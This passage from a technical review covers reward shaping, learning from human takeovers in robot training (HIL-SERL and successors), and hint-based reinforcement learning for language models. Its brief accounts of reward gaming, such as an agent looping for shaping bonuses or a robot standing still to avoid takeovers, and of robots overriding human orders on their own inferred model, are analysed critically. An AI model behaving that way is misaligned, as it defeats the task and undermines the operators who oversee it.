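where Q is the best achievable value under the original reward and Q′ the best achievable value with the extra reward. Every action in a state loses the same amount, and the best action stays the best.

In the five-step example, let the potential be minus the distance to the goal. The agent's first step towards the goal earns 0.95 × (−4) + 5 = 1.2, a little more than the old bonus. Stepping back again earns 0.95 × (−5) + 4 = −0.75. These are the totals:

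| | Walk to the goal | Go back and forth for ever |
|---|---|---|
| No extra reward | 4.07 | 0 |
| Bonus of 1 for each step closer | 8.60 | 10.26 |
| Potential-based reward | 9.07 | 5.00 |

The potential adds exactly 5 to both, so finishing is still better by 4.07.

The condition on the final state is easy to miss. If the designer uses 5 minus the distance as the potential instead, the program has to set the goal's potential to 0, which adds −4 to the reward for the last step. This only takes back extra reward that the agent collected on the way, so it isn't a penalty for succeeding. Without this condition, an attempt that ended in a ditch beside the goal would keep that extra reward.

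Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of added reward may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about how the environment works. They traced several known failures of shaping to rewards of the wrong form.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* explains why potential-based shaping is safe. The shaping acts as a kind of first guess, which experience gradually replaces. An agent whose estimates start out higher by Φ(s) makes the same updates throughout learning as one that receives the potential-based reward. In the example, the designer could skip the extra reward and start every estimate at minus the distance.

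A potential therefore cannot repair a bad reward. If the shortcut gives a reward of 10 and the intended route gives 8, the shortcut remains best under any potential. The guarantee also covers only the final policy, not the speed of learning. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares this form with ordinary extra rewards on a humanoid robot and finds that it speeds up learning only marginally, although the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to the scale chosen for them.

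### Turning an instruction into a potential

A potential describes how good a state is, but an instruction specifies an action. *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends potentials to state-action pairs, so that the extra reward becomes γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a). Harutyunyan and colleagues point out that this can punish the agent for following advice. If an expert encourages one action by giving it a potential of 1 and leaving everything else at 0, the agent receives 0 − 1 = −1 when it takes that action and moves on. The expert could avoid this by also setting potentials for whatever comes next, but would need to know where each action leads.

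They proposed to let the program work out the potential. The expert states the bonus they would like to give, R†(s, a), and the agent learns a second set of values from its negative:

Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + β [ −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) ]

The program uses the current Φ as the potential. Once Φ has settled, the bracket is zero on average, so γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals R†(s, a) on average, and this is the bonus the expert asked for. The paper argued that the best policy would stay the same as long as Φ started at 0. In the grid where the plain bonus had trapped the agent, an agent using this method learned faster than one without advice.

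Both claims cannot be true in general. If the agent receives the expert's bonus on average, and that bonus can create a loop, then the best policy can change. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the mistake in the proof. The extra rewards from any moment onwards add up to minus the current potential, not minus the potential at the start of training, so

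Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φₜ(s, a)

where Φₜ is the estimate at time t. Since Φₜ is learned from negative bonuses, subtracting it adds the expected value of all the future bonuses back in, and this value differs between actions.

They demonstrated the problem in a two-by-two grid with an expert who rewarded moves away from the goal. The agent never settled on the shortest route, even with more exploration. Harutyunyan and colleagues had tested only helpful advice, so the flaw had not shown up.

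Adding Φₜ back as a correction whenever the agent chooses an action let it overcome the bad advice, but good advice now slowed it down. Suppose that Φ for a recommended action was −0.5 when the agent received its extra reward and has since fallen to −0.8. The agent's estimate contains a bonus of 0.5 and the correction subtracts 0.8, so the recommended action scores 0.3 lower than if nobody had recommended it.

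Behboudian and colleagues' own method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns Q from the environment reward and Φ from the advice, and takes the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

where ξ (xi) falls from 1 to 0 in equal steps, one per episode. This resembles action biasing, except that Φ includes the long-term value of following the advice. The agent found the best route in the small grid despite the bad expert, and good advice sped up learning in the large grid and on cart pole.

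The speed depends on the schedule. In the small grid, the researchers faded bad advice over 5 episodes and good advice over 50, which was possible only because they knew which advice was good. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) criticises the fixed schedule because it can waste training on bad advice and cut good advice short. PIES also eventually removes all influence of the advice, so the agent ends up taking the shortcut whenever the reward favours it.

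Potential-based guarantees also get weaker in large modern systems. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) examines when they still hold under stored experience, estimates built on other estimates and the rescaling of rewards. For example, an agent that learns from stored steps may reuse extra rewards calculated from an older potential, in which case the terms no longer cancel. Bahrpeyma regards it as an open question how fast the extra reward can change without making learning unstable.

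Potentials suit an expert who can say how close a state is to the goal better than one who only wants to name actions.

### Treating a takeover as the reward

Some tasks have no usable reward. For instance, it is hard to write a program that recognises when a robot has unfolded a cloth. The method in *RLIF* instead bases the reward on when a person decides to take over from the agent. A step earns −1 if the person takes over immediately after it and 0 otherwise, so the agent learns to avoid takeovers.

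People often notice a mistake more easily than they can correct it. A safety driver may take over and slam on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake hard at the last moment, while a car that learned to avoid takeovers would stay out of such situations.

In the simulated tests, one program decided when to take over and another supplied the actions. The deciding program took over with a probability of 0.95 if it judged the expert's action to be better than the agent's by more than a set margin, and with a probability of 0.05 otherwise. These are the results with the weakest experts, on a scale where 100 is the score of a reference expert:

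| Task | Expert's own score | Copying the expert's corrections | Takeovers at random | Takeovers after bad actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | About 10 | 29 | 28 | 64 |
| Walking | About 20 | 12 | 19 | 103 |
| Hopping | About 15 | 25 | 75 | 108 |

The agents did far better than the experts who corrected them, and takeovers after bad actions worked much better than random ones. Random takeovers don't indicate which steps were bad, so the hopping agent that scored 75 with them must also have been learning from something else, perhaps the recorded examples it began with.

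The agents received no task reward in these tests, but they got knowledge of the task indirectly from the program that decided when to take over, which the researchers had trained on data from the same tasks. When the researchers made the program's judgement worse, the agents did worse too. In theory, the agent is guaranteed to do at least as well, apart from an error term, as the better of two policies: the one behind the person's judgement of when to take over and the one behind their corrections. A clumsy operator can train a good agent if their judgement is good, but poor judgement gives the agent a misleading reward even when the operator is skilful.

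With a real person supervising, a robot arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. It succeeded every time after six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes, and unfolded a cloth in 95 per cent of attempts after seven rounds.

A robot can avoid takeovers without doing the task. If it stands still, it earns 0 on every step, the highest possible reward, unless the person takes over when nothing is happening. It also earns 0 if the person has stopped paying attention or cannot see that the peg is only halfway in. A falling takeover rate is therefore poor evidence of success by itself, and the designer needs a separate test of whether the robot finishes the task.

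### Inferring aims from instructions

The agent can treat an instruction as evidence of what the person wants, rather than as an order to follow or a reward to collect. Najar and Chetouani describe systems that match a written command to one of several possible tasks, each with its own reward function, and then plan how to earn that reward. This works only if those tasks include the one the person has in mind.

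*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that has to work out the reward from a person's orders. Each action has features, such as how long it takes, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. Only the person knows the weights. In each round the person orders an action, and the robot can obey or do something else.

The person makes mistakes, but costly ones are rarer. They order action a with a probability proportional to

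e^(Q(a) / β)

where β measures how erratic they are. With two actions, one worth 2 points more than the other, and the β of 2 that the simulations used, the person orders the better action 73 per cent of the time. An obedient robot would take the worse action in the other 27 per cent. A robot that infers the weights can combine evidence from many orders and recognise the occasional slip.

Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model of the person, if it makes the best use of their orders, does at least as well on average as a robot that always obeys. It does better unless the person always gives the best order. To gain this advantage, the robot must sometimes disobey, and in the long run it follows only the orders that are actually best. When the person is erratic, the robot can gain more by using its own judgement, but it takes longer to learn what they want.

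The proof depends heavily on the model. A robot that expects only random slips will take an operator's repeated mistake for a preference. A robot that cannot represent something the person cares about will treat orders based on it as mistakes. For example, if the robot knows how long each route takes but has no feature for radiation, it will reject an order to detour around radiation because the detour is slower, and go straight through.

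Some orders are impossible for such a robot to follow. For example, a robot might have three speeds, slow, medium and fast, and a single feature for speed with values −1, 0 and 1. A positive weight makes fast the best choice, and a negative weight makes slow the best. No weight makes medium the single best choice, so the robot can't learn to prefer medium, however often a person asks for it.

In the simulations, a robot that lacked some of the person's features could do worse than one that simply obeyed. A robot with irrelevant extra features still did better than an obedient one, and it obeyed more often than a robot with exactly the right features. Giving the robot too many features is therefore safer than giving it too few.

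Adding a potential-based reward leaves the best actions unchanged, so even a complete record of a person's best actions cannot show whether their reward includes one. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes that combining different kinds of data can remove some of this ambiguity.

Milli and colleagues also give the robot a way to check its model. It obeys the first ten orders even if it estimates that another action is better. During this time, it takes each order separately and finds the weights that would make that order most likely. With the right features, those weights should nearly always make the ordered action the best one. If they often don't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. This robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

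These results come from simulated people and from rounds in which actions don't affect the next round, a much simpler setting than most reinforcement learning tasks. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, but for now should err on the side of obedience. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, likewise note that an autonomous machine can be wrong, and that operators should not always accept its refusal.

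## Training a robot with a person who can take over

A robot arm that learns with real objects faces most of the difficulties described so far at once, and its random movements can also break things. Much recent work on this problem builds on HIL-SERL. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole HIL-SERL procedure, from the first camera images to the finished policy.

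### The HIL-SERL procedure

The operator starts by steering the arm through the task with a SpaceMouse, a hand controller that can be pushed and twisted in any direction, and marks the moments of success. About 200 images of success and 1,000 of anything else are enough, and collecting them takes around five minutes. A small network learns to tell the two apart, usually with an accuracy above 95 per cent. The reward is 1 when the network detects success and 0 otherwise. If the network misclassifies images, the operator records more examples like them.

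Next, the operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a demonstration buffer. The robot then begins to practise, choosing a movement ten times a second. When it gets stuck or starts to go wrong, the operator takes control with the SpaceMouse and hands it back afterwards. The program stores the robot's own steps in a second buffer and the operator's corrections in both buffers.

While the robot practises, a learning program draws half of each batch from each buffer, updates the value estimates and the policy, and regularly sends the new policy to the robot. Equal sampling keeps the robot's data from outnumbering the human data in each batch. If the demonstration buffer holds 2,000 steps and the practice buffer 30,000, the program draws each demonstrated step 15 times as often as one of the robot's own.

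Luo and colleagues found that the robot improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let it explore. They advise against repeatedly steering the robot all the way to success in long takeovers, especially early in training, because this makes the value estimates too high. The network probably attributes successes to the robot's own actions that only the operator could have achieved from those states.

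### Learning from actions the robot did not choose

HIL-SERL can use the operator's steps because its algorithm, like Q-learning, is off-policy: it can learn from actions its own policy did not choose. It moves the estimate for action a in state s towards

r + γQ(s′, a′)

where a′ is an action that the robot's current policy would choose in the next state, s′. The reward and the next state are facts about what action a did, so they are equally valid whether the robot or the operator chose it. What the operator did next plays no part in the target.

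This is also why the robot can become faster than the people who taught it. When the task was to push a memory card into a motherboard, a policy that imitated the operator took an average of 8.3 seconds, or 83 steps, and HIL-SERL's policy took 4.8 seconds. Discounting makes the reward worth more when the robot finishes sooner, and pure imitation has no such incentive. With the discount factor of 0.97 used for this task, a reward of 1 at the end is worth about 0.08 at the start of the slower attempt and 0.24 at the start of the faster one.

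A takeover also solves a search problem that a list of allowed actions could not, because it gives the robot a useful place to search without ruling anything out. Each command to the arm has six numbers, three for movement and three for rotation, and each can take any value from −1 to 1. Suppose a delicate moment requires every number to be within 0.1 of the right value. A random command succeeds once in a million (10⁶) tries, or once in a trillion with two arms. If the operator shows one good command and the robot then varies each number by up to 0.2 in either direction, it succeeds about once in 64 (2⁶) tries.

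### Results on real tasks

Luo and colleagues trained robots to assemble parts of a computer, a shelf and a car dashboard, to pass an object from one arm to another, and to flip an object in a pan. They also trained a robot to use a whip to knock one block out of a Jenga tower without toppling it. They mainly compared their method with HG-DAgger, which also lets a person take over but trains the policy to imitate the person's actions, without a reward. Both methods had the same number of attempts and a similar amount of correction.

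| Task | Training (hours) | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL | Time per attempt (seconds), imitation / HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% | 8.3 / 4.8 |
| Picking up and plugging in a USB cable | 2.5 | 26% | 100% | 13.4 / 6.7 |
| Clipping a cable in place | 1.25 | 95% | 100% | 7.2 / 4.2 |
| Fitting a dashboard panel with two arms | 2 | 41% | 100% | 20.3 / 8.8 |
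| Threading a timing belt with two arms | 6 | 2% | 100% | 9.1 / 7.2 |

Across the 12 separately trained tasks, average success rose from 49.7 to 100 per cent, and the robots worked about 1.8 times faster. Training took between 1 and 2.5 hours for every task except the timing belt. Each task's success rate comes from 100 tests, so the finished policies were reliable, but the tests don't show how often a new training session would go equally well.

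This comparison measures the value of learning from a reward, because both methods had corrections. To measure the value of the corrections, the researchers removed them and gave the robot 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 or so:

| Human data | Memory card | Dashboard | Flipping an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
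| Full HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the two assembly tasks, ten times as many demonstrations could not replace the corrections, probably because the robot could learn to recover from its own mistakes only from the corrections. Flipping needed no corrections, and the operator gave none even in the full version, because a person can't usefully take over mid-flip. The same was true of the Jenga task.

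During HIL-SERL's training, the share of steps under human control fell to zero. Takeovers were long at first and became shorter as the robot needed help with fewer mistakes. With HG-DAgger, takeovers did not consistently become less frequent. Tests without an operator confirmed that HIL-SERL's robots no longer needed help.

### What the rest of the system contributes

The robot's controller, as well as its operator, helped keep training times short. In most of the tasks, the controller turns the robot's commands into forces 1,000 times a second. It acts like a spring between the gripper and its target position, so a distant target would produce a dangerous pull. The controller therefore limits how far away the target can be. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and a limit of 1 centimetre, for example, the spring can pull with no more than 10 newtons. This lets the robot try random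 movements against a motherboard without wrecking it.

The robot processes its camera images with a network already trained to recognise objects in ordinary photographs, so it doesn't have to learn to see from scratch. It also measures its position from where the gripper started, not from a fixed point in the room. Because the starting point varies between attempts, the robot learns to move relative to its target, and it managed to insert the memory card even when somebody moved the motherboard.

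Someone or something must also reset the task after each attempt. A scripted movement reset the memory card task, but a person reset the dashboard, timing belt and Jenga tasks, so a person was still needed even when the takeover rate was zero. In the Jenga task, the person also judged each attempt.

Luo and colleagues did not remove the controller or the trained vision network to see how much each contributed. But the robot trained without human data had both and never succeeded, so these two components are not enough on their own.

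### Valuing what the operator did

Most of the newer methods keep this procedure but change how the robot learns from its operator. E2HiL, AutoSERL and UniIntervene++ are designed to reduce the operator's work, while GAINS, SiLRI and BEE account for poor or badly timed corrections. The earlier RLIF turns the takeovers into a reward signal.

In HIL-SERL, a reward at the end of a long task is slow to affect the value estimates for early steps, so the robot may at first give a low value to an operator's action that led to success. ReF-HIL addresses this by training a second set of value estimates, mainly on successful human experience, and using it as a minimum for the first.

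For each state, this second learner supplies a reference action, which is roughly what a successful operator would do, and an estimate of its value, I(s). The robot's own estimate for the reference action is B(s). Training adds a penalty proportional to

[max(0, I(s) − B(s))]²

If I is 0.6 and B is 0.2, the difference of 0.4 gives a penalty of 0.16. If B is 0.8, there is no penalty, so the robot can still discover that the action is better than the human data suggested.

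The robot values any other action by how much better or worse it is than the reference. When the operator takes over, ReF-HIL lowers the values of up to ten of the robot's preceding actions relative to the reference. The operator can also mark a state as beyond recovery, which lowers the reference value there as well. HIL-SERL has no such signal. It stores the operator's actions but does not use the fact that the operator stepped in.

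The "fence" around human actions then changes the values of everything outside it to

B(s) − c − (distance from the reference action)²

where c is a small cost. These actions can never look better than the reference, however optimistic the network is about movements it has never tried.

The Tsinghua group gave every method the same 20 demonstrations and tested each final policy 60 times:

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | ReF-HIL |
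|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 86.7% | 16.7% | 55.0% | 100% |
| Unscrewing a cap | 76.7% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 100% |
| Fitting a gear | 38.3% | 6.7% | 10.0% | 95.0% |
| Picking up and inserting a plug | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Routing two cable branches | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 95.0% |

The minimum on the value estimates mattered most in the longest task, cable routing, where success fell from 95 to 46.7 per cent without it. The researchers also compared the estimates along one successful cable-routing attempt with the return the robot actually received. After about five minutes of training, the average error was 0.136 with the human reference and 0.648 without it.

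Removing the fence lowered success at cable routing by 18.3 percentage points, but it raised success at fitting the gear from 95 to 100 per cent and roughly halved the length of an attempt. Fitting the gear needs only small adjustments, so the fence could save little searching there and may have kept the robot close to clumsy corrections. The paper's error margins reflect differences between batches of tests, not between training sessions, so a gap of five points in either direction is weak evidence.

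### Treating a takeover as a preference

An operator who pulls the gripper away from a table edge doesn't necessarily want the robot to copy that exact movement. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, therefore treat each takeover as a comparison, in which the operator preferred one action to the one the robot had proposed. Alongside ordinary reinforcement learning, they train the policy to reduce

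β(s) × [distance to the operator's action − distance to the rejected action]

where β(s) is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on the state.

Suppose an action is a single number, and the robot proposed 0.2 but the operator chose 0.8. If the policy now chooses 0.5, it is equally far from both, and the bracket is 0. At 0.8 the bracket falls to −0.6 because the policy has moved toward the operator's choice. At 0.9 it is still −0.6. An imitation penalty would pull the policy back to 0.8, but this penalty lets it go further in the direction the operator indicated.

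The weight depends on whether the operator's action still looks better than the robot's. In states where the operator took over, its target is

1 / (1 + e^−A)

where A is the estimated value of the operator's action minus that of the policy's current action. If the operator's action is worth 0.7 more, the target is 0.67. If the two are equal it is 0.5, and if the robot's is worth 0.7 more it is 0.33. As the robot improves, the operator's old preferences count for less, though not by much. With a single reward of 1, values lie roughly between 0 and 1, so the target stays between about 0.27 and 0.73.

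Mo and colleagues trained a robot arm to press a bell, push a ball and move a sandbag. These are the success rates without an operator:

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | OHP-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a bell | 64% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Pushing a ball | 26% | 36% | 46% | 70% |
| Moving a sandbag | 12% | 16% | 66% | 68% |

OHP-RL's clearest advantage is in pushing the ball. On the sandbag it is about level with SiLRI until the operator's corrections become less precise. In a further test, the operator only moved the robot away from danger, without putting it on a good path to the goal. SiLRI, which partly copies the corrections, fell from 66 to 30 per cent, while OHP-RL fell from 68 to 52. This fits the arithmetic, since a correction that moves the robot away from a bad action can be useful even if it is a poor action to copy.

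The bell task also shows that a takeover can supply information missing from the reward. The robot gets the same reward whether it presses the bell from above or swipes at it from the side, which risks tipping the bell over. A robot trained without the preferences often moved sideways near the bell, while one trained with them came down from above.

The preferences could not replace the reward, however. Without reinforcement learning, success at pressing the bell fell to 34 per cent. The variable weight also helped, since a fixed weight of 0.5 gave 76 per cent. But a version that trained the weight towards 0.5 in every takeover state also reached 100 per cent and was only slightly slower, taking 3.0 seconds instead of 2.4. Most of the benefit in this easy task may therefore come from giving the preferences less weight where nobody has intervened, and less from comparing values.

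### Why HIL-SERL's scores vary so much

HIL-SERL succeeded every time in its developers' tests but almost never in the ReF-HIL comparison. The tasks were similar enough to make this gap surprising. HIL-SERL learned to pick up and plug in a USB cable in its developers' tests, but it failed completely at picking up and inserting a plug in the ReF-HIL comparison.

A third group (Qiao, Ouyang and colleagues, *Semantics-to-Contact*, 2026) trained HIL-SERL on six tasks involving chargers, USB plugs and test tubes.

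| Who ran HIL-SERL | Tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Its developers | 12 | 100% on each |
| Qiao and colleagues, same scene as in training | 6 | 80–100%, average 90.8% |
| Mo and colleagues | 3 | 98%, 36% and 16% |
| The ReF-HIL group | 5 | 0–16.7% |

One likely cause is training time. ReF-HIL needed about an hour at most to reach 90 per cent success, and the other methods followed the same update schedule. HIL-SERL's developers usually trained for one to two and a half hours, although their figure includes resets and pauses. If a comparison stops soon after the faster method has finished, the slower one may not have learned the task yet. But time can't be the whole explanation, because Qiao and colleagues report 19 successes out of 20 at picking up a charger and inserting it after 30 minutes, counting only the time the learning program spent on updates.

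The robot may also explain the different results. ReF-HIL had to adapt the published program to a different arm with a different kind of controller, and HIL-SERL depends heavily on its controller. The operator may matter just as much. An operator who rescues the robot with long takeovers can distort the value estimates, so two people running identical code may get very different results. Operators in a comparison also usually know which method they are training.

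HIL-SERL's success rate fell from 90.8 per cent to zero when Qiao and colleagues put a patterned cloth on the table, or lit it with strong sunlight or coloured light. It fell to 9.2 per cent with a red cloth and a flashing light. Their method, which replaces the background of the training images with random textures and uses a vision-language model to find the target, succeeded in 69 to 84 per cent of attempts under the same changes. A robot that has learned a task well could therefore score poorly if the laboratory's lighting changes between training and testing.

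None of the papers tests these explanations against each other. Even the ranking of the older methods varies between tests. Imitation does worse than HIL-SERL in tests by HIL-SERL's developers but better in all five of the ReF-HIL tasks. The newer methods clearly worked for the people who built them, but the size of their lead over HIL-SERL is a poor guide to what another laboratory would see.

### A construction installer as the instructor

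In all these experiments, the operator's main skill is controlling a robot. In *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) set out to use a tradesperson's skill instead. The task is to fit a prefabricated window into a wall opening with 2 millimetres of clearance on each side. A small error in the angle can jam the window, and pushing harder makes it worse. An experienced installer knows when to pull back, how far to tilt the window and when to try again, but would struggle to write this down as rules.

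The whole study took place in a physics simulator. The operator recorded 50 demonstrations with a SpaceMouse, then supervised three hours of training. They took over when the window stopped moving, the visible gap closed up or the suction gripper began to lose its hold. The only reward was for a window that ended up within 2 millimetres of its target position, nearly still and facing the right way. (The limit on the angle is loose, at about 18 degrees, although the opening itself would prevent most of that tilt.)

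The method differs from HIL-SERL in two main ways. The robot chooses ten actions at a time, enough for one second of movement, so it can learn "pull back, tilt, push" as a unit. It also learns a range of possible movements from the recorded data instead of averaging them. If an installer sometimes frees a window by tilting it left and sometimes right, averaging the two movements would produce no tilt.

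In the first experiment, the window started on a rack in nearly the same position each time. In the second, it started at a random position on the ground. These are the success rates in 100 tests, with the minutes of takeover during training in brackets:

| Method | From the rack | From the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only, no further learning | 85% (0) | 87% (0) |
| Three hours of practice, no takeovers | 87% (0) | 76% (0) |
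| Practice with takeovers, one action at a time | 53% (17) | 56% (35) |
| HIL-SERL | 92% (20) | 82% (26) |
| Full method | 100% (12) | 100% (15) |

In the first two rows, three hours of practice without an operator left the robot performing about as well as it had after the demonstrations, or possibly worse. The same amount of practice with 12 to 15 minutes of takeovers brought it to 100 per cent. In the second experiment, the robot without takeovers picked up the window 94 per cent of the time and always got it into the opening, but seated it only 81 per cent of the time. The operator's help mattered most after the window touched the frame, which is when an installer's knowledge should be most useful.

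The operator spent only 15 minutes on takeovers but had to be present for the full three hours, because nobody could predict when the robot would jam. The demonstrations would add about 25 minutes if each took half a minute, not counting the time between them. That would bring the operator's total time to nearly three and a half hours.

The evidence is also weaker than the perfect scores suggest. Jin and colleagues report one training session for each method, with the same person giving all the demonstrations and takeovers. They argue that if they repeated the sessions, changes in the operator's tiredness and timing would be hard to separate from differences between the methods. That is a real difficulty, but it also applies to the sessions they ran. Without retraining, the robot succeeded 87 to 100 per cent of the time with windows of other sizes, though again only in simulation. On a building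 site, wood gets crushed, seals deform and suction cups leak, and the robot would need a camera to detect whether the window is properly seated.

The study also does not show how much the instructor's trade expertise helped. Jin and colleagues sometimes call the instructor an installer and sometimes a skilled operator, and they do not describe the person's experience of fitting windows. They did not train a robot with somebody who knew the SpaceMouse but had never fitted a window. If that person's robot did equally well, the useful skill would be steering the arm, and a construction firm would not need to take an installer off the job for an afternoon.

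## Training language models with expert hints

A language model can be the agent as well as the interpreter of a person's instructions. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems, where a program can check the answers. On the hardest problems, the model may never produce a correct answer, so it gets no reward to learn from, like a robot that never reaches its goal.

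The state is the problem plus everything the model has written so far. An action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and a solution can take thousands of tokens. The reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Unlike an untrained robot, the model starts with a sensible policy that solves many problems, but it fails repeatedly on others. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, 32 attempts at each problem in a large mathematics collection. It found a correct answer to fewer than half of the problems.

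### When every attempt fails

A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares the model's attempts with one another. The model answers the same problem several times, a program scores the answers, and each one receives an advantage:

A = (score − average score of the batch) / standard deviation of the batch

GRPO makes the tokens of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. These are the advantages for a batch of eight:

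| Scores | Average | Correct answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |

When all eight of the model's answers to a problem fail, it learns nothing from that problem. A single success changes all eight advantages. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of eight has a less than 1 per cent chance of containing a success. If a hint raises the success rate to one in five, that chance rises to 83 per cent.

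Qu and colleagues first tried to train the model without hints. They rewarded it for choosing less predictable tokens, but this made its writing more and more random, and it solved no more of the hard problems. Directed exploration also helps little, because almost every text is a new state.

Adding easier problems also backfired. After training on a mix of 256 easy and 256 hard problems, the model solved 24 per cent of hard problems within 16 attempts, compared with 33 per cent after training on the hard ones alone. The researchers attribute this to "ray interference", in which training tends to keep improving performance on problems that already give a reward and hold back progress on those that don't.

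### Turning a solution into a hint

As a remedy, the designer adds the first part of a written solution to each hard problem and instructs the model to continue from there. The program rewards the model if its final answer is correct. Some attempts now succeed, so GRPO can compare them with the failed ones. As training goes on, the designer usually shortens the hints or uses them less, because the model will have to work without them afterwards.

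*QuestA* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains why hints reduce the number of attempts a model needs, using the example of a solution with two difficult steps. If the model gets each step right once in 100 attempts, it needs about 10,000 attempts to get both right. A hint that supplies the first step cuts this to about 100. Naming actions reduced the number of attempts in the ten-step task in the same way.

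GRPO trains the model only on the tokens it produced, so the model does not usually learn to write the hint itself. (Orders in the directed policy gradient have the same drawback.) So it is not obvious that practice with hints should help the model solve the whole problem.

### POPE: half the practice without hints

POPE (privileged on-policy exploration) uses the beginnings of human-written solutions as hints. For each problem, it tries several lengths and keeps the shortest hint from which the untrained model can reach the answer at least once. If none works, it picks a random beginning shorter than a quarter of the solution. The model practises on equal numbers of hinted and unhinted problems throughout training, so the hints are not phased out.

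Qu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on problems it had failed in all 128 attempts. The table shows its success rates without hints, including on AIME and HMMT, two mathematics competitions not used in the training. The figures are for a single attempt, except in the second column.

| Training | Hard problems | Hard problems, within 16 attempts | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
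| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, no hints | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| POPE | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
| Imitating the full solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33.9% | 24.5% |
| No hints, 1,000 easy problems added | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
| POPE, 1,000 easy problems added | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% | 40.5% |

Training without hints did surprisingly well. Even the untrained model solved some of the problems thought to be impossible within 16 attempts, so it had a few lucky successes to learn from. Hints helped most when the mix included many easy problems, raising single-attempt success on the hard ones from 2.2 to 14.0 per cent. The gains on the competitions are less certain, since the improvement on AIME 2025, from 49.6 to 53.1 per cent, amounts to about one of its 30 problems.

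Copying the solutions lowered the model's performance on both competitions, probably because people's solutions read very differently from the model's own reasoning. LUFFY, the method in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (2025), mixes expert solutions with the model's own attempts, so that the model mainly imitates at first and explores more later. Qu and colleagues could not get LUFFY to train stably on their hard problems.

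One proposed explanation for the transfer from hinted to unhinted problems is that the hint puts the model at a promising intermediate point, and the model learns how to finish from there. While doing so, it often revisits earlier steps and works them out in its own way. Without the hint, it then only has to reach a point near those it has already practised from.

To test this explanation, the researchers told the model to continue without repeating or paraphrasing the hint. It then solved more problems with hints and fewer without them, as their explanation predicts. So the hint that makes practice easiest is not necessarily the best for learning.

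### QuestA: half the solution, then a quarter

QuestA takes its hints from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. Li and colleagues selected 26,000 difficult problems from a public collection and trained Nemotron-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics. For the first 100 training steps the model saw half of each solution, and for the next 1,900 it saw a quarter. The researchers also ran the same training without hints and with the longer hints throughout. These are the average scores on five mathematics benchmarks, with no hints in the tests:

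| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 53.1% |
| No hints, 2,000 steps | 60.4% |
| Half the solution throughout, 2,000 steps | 60.3% |
| Half, then a quarter, 1,100 steps | 61.1% |
| Half, then a quarter, 2,000 steps | 63.3% |

Most of the ten-point improvement came from practising on hard problems, and the hints added less than three points. The model trained with hints also needed only about half as many steps to match the one trained without them. But hints that always revealed half the solution gave no advantage by the end of training.

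Hints that gave a quarter of the solution made the problems only slightly easier. Before training, the model failed all eight attempts on 3,812 of the 26,000 problems without a hint, on 3,155 with a quarter of the solution, and on 143 with half. The model therefore spent 95 per cent of its training on problems nearly as hard as the originals. Removing the hints completely in a third stage brought no further gain.

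### Whether the skill survives without the hint

Other groups have found smaller gains from QuestA, or none. Le, Hua and Chawla (2026) used it to train two small Qwen3 models in *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering*, then tested the models on their training problems with and without the hints. Without them, the share of problems solved within eight attempts was 27 percentage points lower for the smaller model and 11 points lower for the larger.

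That drop alone does not show that the models had become dependent on hints, because half a solution makes a problem easier for anyone. It is more informative that the QuestA models scored slightly lower than ordinary GRPO on competition mathematics without hints, at 34.8 against 35.7 per cent and 49.9 against 50.5. However, Le and colleagues describe QuestA as giving half the solution and do not mention the later stage with a quarter, so they may have tested a version in which the hints never get shorter.

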